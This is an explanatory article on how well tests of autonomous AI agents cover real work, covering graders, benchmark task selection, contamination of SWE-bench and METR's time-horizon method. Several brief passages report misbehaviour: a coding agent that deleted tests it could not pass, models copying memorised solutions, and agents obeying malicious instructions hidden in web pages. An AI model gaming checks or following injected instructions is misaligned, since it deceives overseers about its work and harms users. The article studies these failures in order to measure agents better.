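# Evaluation coverage for autonomous AI agents

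## What an agent evaluation is and what coverage means

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that works towards a given goal over many steps, choosing its own actions. It is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Such agents write software, search the web, operate other programs and deal with customers. In an agent evaluation, someone sets the agent a task, lets it act, and applies a rule to decide how well it did.

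Developers evaluate agents to compare models and decide what to release, and safety researchers evaluate them to find out what harm they could do. Both groups test a limited number of situations and draw conclusions about many more. How far the results support those conclusions depends on coverage, which is how much the tests sample of the range of tasks, conditions and behaviours that matter in use.

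### One cancellation from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a well-known benchmark (a fixed, published set of tasks used to compare systems), and *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended it. One part of the benchmark simulates an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Under the airline's written policy, an agent may cancel a booking if no part of it has been flown and one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's travel insurance covers the reason. The refund goes to the original payment method within five to seven business days.

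Suppose a customer booked an economy ticket at 8 p.m. yesterday, and by 3 p.m. today her plans have changed. She qualifies, with five hours left.

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a bare model has no memory between calls; it answers one prompt and stops. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it the policy and a list of tools, passes each tool request to the right function, feeds the result back, and decides when to stop. Model and scaffold together make up the agent, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of "an agent" measures the two working together. Many authors call the scaffold a harness, which is easy to confuse with the evaluation harness, the separate software that sets up tasks, runs agents on them, records what happens and computes scores.

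The environment is everything the agent can observe and change. Here it consists of the reservation database, twelve tools (six that read and six that write), and the customer. A second language model plays the customer, following a script the agent cannot see.

A run is one attempt at the task. In a good run, the agent asks for the customer's ID and reservation number, looks up the booking, sees that she has not taken any of the flights, and compares the booking time with the current time. It asks why she wants to cancel, says what it is about to do, and waits for an explicit yes. Then it calls the cancellation tool and tells her when the refund will arrive. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including messages, tool calls, tool results and any reasoning the model wrote down.

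The last part is the grader, which decides whether the run succeeded. It can be a program, a rubric, a person or another model. Yao and colleagues use a program that compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced, and checks that the agent's messages contained the facts the customer needed. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the program multiplies them, so a run earns 1 only if it passes both. The main score is the average over runs and tasks.

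This grader does not check the agent's intermediate steps, and the cancellation tool does not enforce the policy either, since it cancels any reservation it receives. An agent that never checked this customer's booking date would therefore leave the database in the same state and also score 1. Yao and colleagues concede that a score of 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient, such as when an agent processes a return without asking the customer to confirm. Graders also fail good work. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks keeps only 26 of the original 50, partly because some answer keys required cancellations that the policy forbids.

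A weak grader also allows reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task as intended. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose finished patch passes the tests, but whose trajectory shows that it deleted the tests it could not pass.

### What software testers count

Software testers used the term "coverage" long before AI agents existed. Line coverage, or statement coverage, is the share of a program's executable lines that tests run at least once. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes at the program's decision points that tests reach, so fully covering an "if" statement requires running it with the condition both true and false. Both measure how much of the program the tests executed, not whether its outputs were correct.

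A small example shows how wide that gap can be. A programmer writes the airline's 24-hour rule as code and mistypes the number:

```
def refundable(hours_since_booking):
    if hours_since_booking <= 42:
        return True
    return False
```

One test checks that a booking made 19 hours ago gets a refund, and another checks that a booking made 60 hours ago does not. Both pass, and together they run every line and both branches, so line coverage and branch coverage are both 100%. Yet every customer who cancels between 24 and 42 hours after booking still gets a refund they are not owed. Coverage would be 100% even if the tests never checked the results.

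Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether test suites with higher code coverage catch more faults. They assembled 31,000 suites for five large Java programs by drawing at random from the developers' own tests, planted small artificial faults in the programs, and counted how many each suite caught. Large suites tend to have high coverage and catch many faults simply because they are large, so the researchers also compared suites of equal size. Among these, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted no better than simple ones. Low coverage is still useful to know about because a test cannot find a fault in code it never runs, but a high figure should not be treated as a sign of quality.

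### Why the idea transfers badly to agents

Part of every agent is ordinary code, and line and branch coverage apply to it as they do to other software. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten popular open-source agents and found that the developers' tests executed on average 49% of the lines and 37% of the branches. In scaffold code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool request and acts on it, the tests executed 44% of the lines on average, ranging from 5% in one agent to 93% in another. These tests caught about a third of the faults the researchers planted in this code. New tests the researchers generated for it exposed 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown.

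So scaffolds should be tested better than they are, but even a perfect test of the scaffold would miss the decision that matters most to the airline, which is whether to apply the 24-hour rule. That rule is an English sentence in the model's instructions rather than an "if" statement in the code, and the model may fail to apply it. The software that runs a neural network executes much the same lines whatever the prompt, so a single "hello" could cover most of them, and testers have no list of the agent's branches to check.

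Testing a case once is also not enough to cover it. A conventional program normally gives the same output for the same input, but a language model's output is partly random. The same customer making the same request may get a correct cancellation in one run and a refusal in the next.

The agent's own actions also change the situations it faces later. If it cancels the wrong reservation at step four, it faces an altered database and an annoyed customer from step five onwards, which the test writer probably did not specify. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop that can persist for hundreds of steps, in which an early error may become visible only at the end. A conventional program can change its surroundings too, but its branches are fixed in its code.

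Some researchers have tried to build a substitute. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines agent coverage as a set of five fractions, of which the simplest is tool coverage:

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{\text{number of different tools called during the tests}}{\text{number of tools available}}$$

If an agent has ten tools and the tests call three of them, tool coverage is 0.30. This measure is useful for finding tools that no test has called, but it does not distinguish one trivial call from a hundred varied ones. *AgentAssay* acknowledges this limitation and tries to address it with a separate measure of input diversity. In the airline example, one call to the cancellation tool covers that tool completely, whether or not the customer was entitled to cancel, and determining her entitlement is the only difficult part of the task.

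Huo and colleagues report that no widely accepted standard of adequacy exists for agent tests, and that developers rely on their own judgement about edge cases and tolerable failure rates. For now, coverage of an agent is best understood in terms of sampling, meaning which of the situations that matter in use the tests included and which they left out. Nobody has a complete list of those situations, so any single percentage for overall coverage would be spurious.

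### Seven places to look for gaps

It is still possible to say where the omissions tend to be. A test suite, meaning any set of tasks and graders that someone keeps for testing, can fall short in at least these respects:

- Tasks: the suite may leave out kinds of request that users bring. If every customer in it is entitled to a refund, an agent that refunds everybody gets full marks.
- Task length: the suite may hold only short tasks when real work is long. An agent that cancels single bookings reliably may lose track while rearranging a trip for a whole family, and Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers, found that success on sub-tasks does not reliably carry over to whole tasks.
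- Environments: the test setting may be tidier than the real one. Sierra, the company behind the airline benchmark, reports that agents working by voice lag behind those working by text, and that once an agent mishears a name or an email address, everything after that point fails.
- Conduct on the way: the grader may check the result and ignore how the agent reached it. An agent could open other customers' reservations while hunting for the right one and leave no trace in the final database.
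- Rare failures: a suite may contain too few runs to show something that seldom happens. If an agent refunds the wrong person once in a thousand runs, a suite of 50 runs has about a 5% chance of catching it.
- Goals without a single right answer: the suite may include only requests with one correct outcome, because those are easy to grade. Yao and colleagues wrote their customers' instructions so that only one final database was possible, which leaves no room for the traveller who wants to get home "cheaply, but not at some awful hour".
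- Versions of the system: a result belongs to the version that produced it. If the airline changes the model or rewrites a paragraph of the policy, last month's score describes an agent that no longer exists; Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat such evidence as expired until someone retests the parts that the change affects.

A test suite can cover one aspect of an agent's work thoroughly and another barely at all. For example, ten thousand different cancellation requests, all typed politely and graded on the final state of the database, would cover only a small part of what an airline agent has to do.

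### Best performance and usual performance

The right kind of sample depends on whether the tester wants to know what the agent can do at its best or what it usually does.

The first matters when one success is enough. Someone who wants to know whether an agent could break into a company's network should give it a strong scaffold, a large budget and many attempts, because an attacker would do the same. Evaluators call this effort elicitation. If they do too little of it, they get a low score and mistake it for inability. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. Among other faults, the grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the bugs and used a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%.

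The airline's manager wants to know how often customers get what they need. To find out, she needs test requests in roughly the proportions in which customers make them, the scaffold she will deploy, and a count of every run, including the failures. A suite built for another purpose will mislead her. For example, Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. That is sensible for finding and fixing faults, but the pass rate on such a suite is a poor estimate of how well the agent serves customers overall, because every task comes from a past failure.

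The same agent can look excellent or unreliable depending on how its repeated runs are scored. If an agent succeeds in 75% of independent runs at a task, the chance of at least one success in three runs is about 98%, but the chance that all three succeed is about 42%. Evaluators call the first quantity pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of runs. A programmer who can discard two bad attempts and keep the good one may care about pass@k. If three customers have the same problem, each needs their own run to succeed, so pass^k is more relevant. Pan and colleagues argue that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability, and that a claim of reliability must also state what counts as a failure and under what operating conditions the claim holds.

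### Construct validity

Even a well-chosen sample of tasks can produce a score that doesn't measure what it is named for. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly and have to infer them from answers to a questionnaire. Benchmarks for "reasoning" or "safety" also have to infer a property that can't be observed directly.

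For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About one in eight took all their test items from easily obtained datasets, and another 27% took some. Using such datasets can distort results in ways that are hard to notice. For instance, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles large numbers.

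A benchmark score sometimes tracks a different ability from the one the benchmark is meant to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by accuracy on one widely reported test of social bias was closer to the rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. All 56 benchmarks were single question-and-answer tests, so the finding does not apply directly to agents, but there is no obvious reason why agent benchmarks would avoid the same problem.

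Coverage is one component of construct validity. Psychologists call it content validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of its subject or only a part that is easy to measure. Repeating the test does not fix poor coverage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time while leaving out much of its subject.

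The validity of a score also depends on what people conclude from it. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) takes this view from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that validity is a property of how a test is interpreted, not of the test itself. The airline benchmark's score is a fair measure of whether an agent leaves the database in the right state, but it doesn't show that the agent follows airline policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of τ²-bench, separates three things that a single "success" combines: whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether its decision to commit to an action was right. The agent that never checked the booking date handled the task and was right to cancel, but it still scored 1 despite breaking the policy.

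## Which tasks enter a test suite and which are left out

A test suite should sample a defined population of tasks. An airline manager who needs a realistic mix of requests would first define that population, such as every request that reaches the agent in a year. She would then draw requests from it and weight the results by how common each kind of request is or how serious a mistake would be. Suppose 60% of customers want to change a date and 5% want to cancel. If the suite has equal numbers of both requests, its unweighted average won't reflect the success rate her customers see.

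Most teams that build test suites choose tasks without first considering how important or time-consuming each one is. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company, describes how some earlier teams did this by picking tasks from records of their own computer use. The resulting tasks suited computer science academics.

Changing the tasks in a test suite can change its results, even when the evaluators are careful. The research organisation METR estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, and in January 2026 it enlarged its pool from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Some of the change is noise, and the new estimates mostly lie within the old margins of error. But METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty,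 because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It wrote that updating the pool "highlighted the importance of defining the distribution of tasks" it wants to measure.

Sampling error is easier to reduce than bias in the task pool. *SkillHorizon* (2026), which generates long tasks by combining smaller procedures, tests how much the choice of tasks within one pool affects the score. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 42.6% of 500 generated finance tasks. When the researchers repeatedly drew 50 of these tasks, balanced across task families, the score was between 36% and 48% in nine out of ten draws. With 300 tasks, the range narrowed to 41.0–44.3%. Drawing more tasks brings the score closer to 42.6%, but it can't show how far 42.6% is from the agent's success rate in a real finance department.

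### Three ways to decide what belongs

The easiest way to find tasks is to ask people who are readily available. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, collected from 20 AI researchers, AI practitioners and software developers. An average scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 56.5%. Four other experts had to approve each task unanimously, which helps keep out faulty tasks but doesn't identify missing ones. Four of the six groups of tasks are kinds of programming. The other two are research and the use of outside software through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. This selection looks much like the contributors' own work.

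An official list of occupations is a firmer basis for choosing tasks. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) took the US government's classification, removed work that is not mainly digital, and grouped the rest into 55 fields. More than 250 specialists helped build the benchmark by submitting projects they had already completed. The pool now holds 1,490 tasks, 323 of them awaiting final checks. With a language model's help, the researchers also sorted 16 earlier benchmarks into the same fields and found 13 fields that none of them covered. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, covered five fields, and GDPval, a set of professional assignments from economically important occupations, covered 16. Agents' Last Exam has at least one task in every field, which is expected because the researchers defined the fields first and then collected tasks to fill them.

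Scores on Agents' Last Exam have climbed quickly. In the paper's results, the best agent passed 24.0% of the public tasks and none in the hardest tier. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), from the team behind the benchmark, reported 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Claude Opus 5.5 later reached 38.2%, according to *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the project. On a revised set of 122 public tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9%.

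Those 122 tasks cover every field, but unevenly: 19 are in computing and mathematics, 19 in health and medicine, two in law and one in the social sciences. The pass rate counts each task equally, so computing and mathematics carries almost ten times the weight of law. Sun and colleagues deliberately did not choose industries by economic size, so the pass rate does not measure the share of the economy's digital work that agents can complete.

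A third approach starts from demand. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval-Live*, took the 500 most popular skills on ClawHub, a public collection of ready-made procedures for agents, and grouped them into families of work. Each family's weight was its share of the total popularity:

$$w_f = \frac{\text{popularity of the workflows in family } f}{\text{popularity of all workflows}}$$

The researchers used the weights to decide how many task ideas to develop for each family. They do not treat popularity as a measure of how often people do the work or what it is worth, and they plan to repeat the exercise every quarter as tastes change.

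The procedure is close to the textbook one until the last step. From 157 workable candidates, the researchers dropped tasks that every model passed or every model failed in a trial round. They then used an optimisation program to pick 105 tasks, requiring at least one from each family and favouring tasks on which the models finished in the expected order. This makes it easier to distinguish models on a leaderboard. It also means that a task on which a supposedly weaker model wins is less likely to be included, and that the final mix no longer follows demand. The top score, 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, is therefore not an estimate of how much of users' work that model could do.

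### One set of results, two occupations

That 66.7% pass rate combines very different results on two kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all 18 tasks that involved repairing files and programs on a computer, but only 52 of the 87 that involved business services such as email, calendars and customer records. An office that needs only the second kind of work should expect a pass rate nearer 60%. No model passed more than two of the nine personnel tasks.

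Reweighting can also change which system comes out ahead. A headline score is a weighted average,

$$S = \sum_g w_g s_g$$

where $s_g$ is the score on group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of the total. The table takes the group scores from AgencyBench and adds invented weights for a web developer and a market analyst.

| Group of tasks | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Developer's weight | Analyst's weight |
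|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Games | 52.2 | 52.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Front end | 74.7 | 49.3 | 25% | 0% |
| Back end | 61.0 | 49.6 | 35% | 0% |
| Code generation | 50.7 | 24.0 | 30% | 10% |
| Research | 64.4 | 68.8 | 5% | 60% |
| Outside tools | 52.1 | 64.4 | 5% | 30% |
| **Published average** | **56.5** | **47.7** | | |
| **Developer's score** | **61.1** | **43.5** | | |
| **Analyst's score** | **59.3** | **63.0** | | |

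GPT-5.2's weighted score for the analyst is 0.10 × 50.7 + 0.60 × 64.4 + 0.30 × 52.1 = 59.3. Claude Opus 4.5 trails GPT-5.2 by more than 17 points with the developer's weights and leads by almost four with the analyst's, although each model's group scores are the same in both calculations. These group scores are rough because only 32 scenarios are spread over six groups, so the analyst should not choose a model on this basis alone.

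Weights cannot make up for missing tasks. The public Agents' Last Exam has only two legal tasks, so a law firm that gave all the weight to legal tasks would be relying on those two.

### What gets a task admitted

Test suites exclude some kinds of tasks more than others. In their published examples, Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no definite result to check. They accept rebuilding a particular existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. If the only way to score a task is to ask a model whether the result looks right, they send the task back for redesign. These rules are sensible for a test, but a game designer's job is probably closer to the rejected task than to the accepted one.

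One run on this benchmark costs $3–10 on average and takes from tens of minutes to hours, and the researchers stop each run after five hours. Few teams can afford thousands of runs like that, so benchmark developers have a steady incentive to choose tasks that are short and cheap to run, as well as precisely specified and automatically gradable.

Developers want the same qualities in training tasks as in test tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. This works best when attempts are cheap and a program can score them. The tasks that are easiest to test are therefore often the ones models have been trained on most. If so, benchmark scores will tend to overstate how well agents do other work.

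The evidence for this is suggestive. The 2026 synthesis by Albayaydh and colleagues found the most credible progress where tasks were well specified, short and narrow. Sun and colleagues found that two leading models scored about 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. They suspect the gap reflects both much heavier training on programming-like work and real differences in ability. Heavier training of that kind does not easily explain the higher scores in agriculture.

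The synthesis draws on benchmark, taxonomy and audit papers from 2023 to 2026, and groups the failures they report into six kinds:

- Tool calls: agents invent function names, or make up a missing value when they should ask the user for it.
- Planning: agents satisfy each constraint separately but not all of them together. GPT-4 produced an acceptable multi-day travel plan in 0.6% of cases; the best later system, with outside programs checking its plans, managed about 65%.
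- Long tasks: agents lose sight of the goal, reread the same files and repeat commands that have already failed.
- Teams of agents: unclear roles and lost information often cancel out the benefit of dividing the work.
- Safety and security: agents act on unwarranted assumptions, or obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document.
- Measurement: the benchmark itself is at fault. After one team corrected for leaked solutions and weak tests, a coding agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to 4%.

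Many of these figures come from older models, so the list is a better guide to kinds of failure than to current rates. Six papers focus on tool use and only two on safety, but these counts reflect what researchers chose to study rather than how often each kind of failure occurs. Still, several of the failures appear when instructions are vague, constraints accumulate or tasks run long, and admission rules tend to filter out tasks with those conditions.

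Suites can also leave out work because it looks too easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) argues that pursuing ever more specialised problems hides failures on elementary ones. Its 544 simple prompts include counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across four related prompts. The researchers favoured prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so this too is a selected sample. None of the prompts requires an agent, but an office agent that misreads a simple chart will cause trouble even if it does well on doctoral-level physics.

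### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Even a well-chosen task becomes less useful the longer developers work with it. A test is contaminated when its tasks or answers were in a model's training data or the model can look them up. Developers may also train a model on tasks that resemble the test. The model's higher score then reflects real improvement on such tasks, but it no longer predicts much about other work. A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can't separate them.

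SWE-bench Verified was badly contaminated and close to saturation. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report or request and the code as it stood before the change, and hidden tests check whether its solution works without breaking anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 problems and kept 500. The score on those 500 became a standard figure in model announcements.

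OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the solution had to include a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions. Other tests checked for features that the description did not request.

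About 82 problems, or 16% of the suite, are faulty. If nobody can solve them from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models were already within a few points of that.

A model that remembers the original solution can score higher. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Nobody knows how many points models gained this way, but extra points near the ceiling are more likely to come from memory than from skill.

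OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety also switched to it, because models were approaching the ceiling of earlier benchmarks. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the new public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, when it found that about 30% of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* calls for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically as tests.

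OpenAI has an interest in how people score coding models, but others also found problems with SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

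Benchmarks now become outdated within months. When *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced banking, consulting and legal tasks in January, the best agent scored 24.0%. Mercor's current leaderboard, *APEX Benchmarks*, shows a top score of 75.5%, though Mercor revised the task set in between. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine evaluations in its current index and 14 under "legacy", including one of the τ²-Bench sets.

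### What fresh tasks cost

The most direct defence against contamination is to keep tasks private. Agents' Last Exam publishes only about a tenth of its pool. But outsiders cannot check private tasks for faults, and it took repeated public scrutiny to find the faults in SWE-bench. Users of a private suite have to trust whoever maintains it. Private suites are also expensive, because experts have to write new material instead of collecting it from the web. OpenAI says that relying on private authors and trained human graders takes a lot of resources but is increasingly necessary.

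Replacing tasks regularly limits the damage when some leak. The Agents' Last Exam team plans to publish a new subset about every six months, retiring old public tasks and making private ones public. However, this makes scores from different editions hard to compare. Between the archived leaderboard and v1.1, GPT-6 Astra went from 34.2% to 42.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 38.2% to 43.4%, with the same named scaffolds. A reader who missed the change of edition could easily mistake these increases for progress. Rerunning old models on the new tasks would solve this, but it is not always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models after its own update, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

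A program can generate a family of tasks from one template, changing the names, numbers or files in each version. This saves much of the writing and makes memorised answers useless, but the versions are not independent samples of work. Agents' Last Exam, for example, counts 18 machine-part tasks that share one grader and differ only in their input and reference files. An agent could fail all 18 because it misunderstands the underlying procedure, or pass them all because its developers trained it on that template. Generating tasks this way adds little breadth unless someone keeps adding new templates.

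### Comparing systems

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a score can be useful without predicting performance at work. If several agents face the same tasks under the same conditions, the best one should usually score highest, even if all the scores are too high. CAIS tests all models with a uniform setup for this reason. An airline choosing between two agents may not need to know their exact success rates.

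This reply is fair, but it holds only if the flaws affect all the systems alike. Contamination may help one model more than another, and the analyst's example shows that a ranking can depend on the weights. Small gaps are especially suspect. On the 122-task set, Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by four tasks.

A ranking is more robust if one system leads in every group of tasks. GPT-5.2 beats DeepSeek-V3.2 in all six groups of AgencyBench, so no weighting of the groups could put DeepSeek-V3.2 ahead on those results. Someone choosing an agent can check for this whenever group scores are available, before deciding how much each kind of work matters.

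## Measuring performance on long tasks

A good score on short tasks does not guarantee success on long ones, because a long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a single error ruins the task, and errors occur independently of one another. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$P = 0.99^n$$

which is about 90% for 10 steps but only 13% for 200. Halving the error rate to 0.5% per step raises the chance of completing 200 steps to 37%.

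Real agents can do better or worse than this arithmetic predicts. They notice and repair some of their errors, as when a coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. If the agent still makes errors on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of them, it completes 200 steps about 82% of the time. But an early mistake can also ruin the later work that depends on it. An agent that notes down the wrong date when it starts planning a family's trip may carry out every later step correctly and still book all the flights and hotels for the wrong week.

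METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures agents by the length of task they can complete. One reason it gives is that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge that single steps require.

### From human working time to a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. Steps are a poor unit because one agent may write a whole program in a single step and another may take twenty. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

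METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. If a task has no successful times, a researcher usually estimates its length.

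The agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human $t$ hours, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply $p$ falls each time $t$ doubles. The fit uses the $h$ and $b$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

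For example, an agent with $h$ = 8 hours and $b$ = 0.6 has about a 23% chance of completing a 32-hour task. The task is two doublings longer than eight hours, so the exponent in the formula is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2). Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the agent's 80% horizon, which is 2.3 doublings shorter than eight hours, or about 1.6 hours.

The table compares this agent with one that has the same 50% horizon but makes fatal errors at a constant rate, as in the calculation for independent steps.

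| Human time for the task | Logistic curve, b = 0.6 | Constant error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 77% | 84% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 23% | 6% |

Real agents can have flatter curves than either column shows. In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would be almost four hours.

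One reason for the flatness is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips alone would not produce that pattern. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task and tried each one six times, only about 3% of tasks would show six passes or six failures. Much of the apparent gradual loss of reliability on longer tasks therefore comes from a growing share of tasks that the agent cannot do at all.

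### What a horizon does not mean

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could divide them up. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

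The people who set the human times are also new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or freelance contractor, who has to read the code before changing it. An employee who wrote the code might finish the same job much faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do eight hours of that employee's work.

A horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

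Even on suitable tasks, a 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks. The example agent with the eight-hour horizon has a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### How the suite ran out of long tasks

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, METR had plenty of tasks that were too hard for the best agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate horizons more than triple each year, and a suite has to add longer tasks just as quickly to keep up.

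Version 1.1 of METR's task suite, from January 2026, expanded it to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the other 26. The extra tasks still lowered the upper end of the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

In January, Cotra, who works at METR, expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks, and her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. The upper end of the interval is so high because the suite had few tasks that Opus 4.6 reliably failed. With so few, the data show that the agent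 is good, but not at what task length its success rate drops to half.

With so few long tasks, the results began to depend on statistical details. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had included a penalty on steep curves that made every curve slightly too flat. When an agent passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less.

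A METR researcher then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that should have been very easy. When the researcher replaced all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so failures on easy tasks flatten the entire curve and move the 50% point to longer tasks. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

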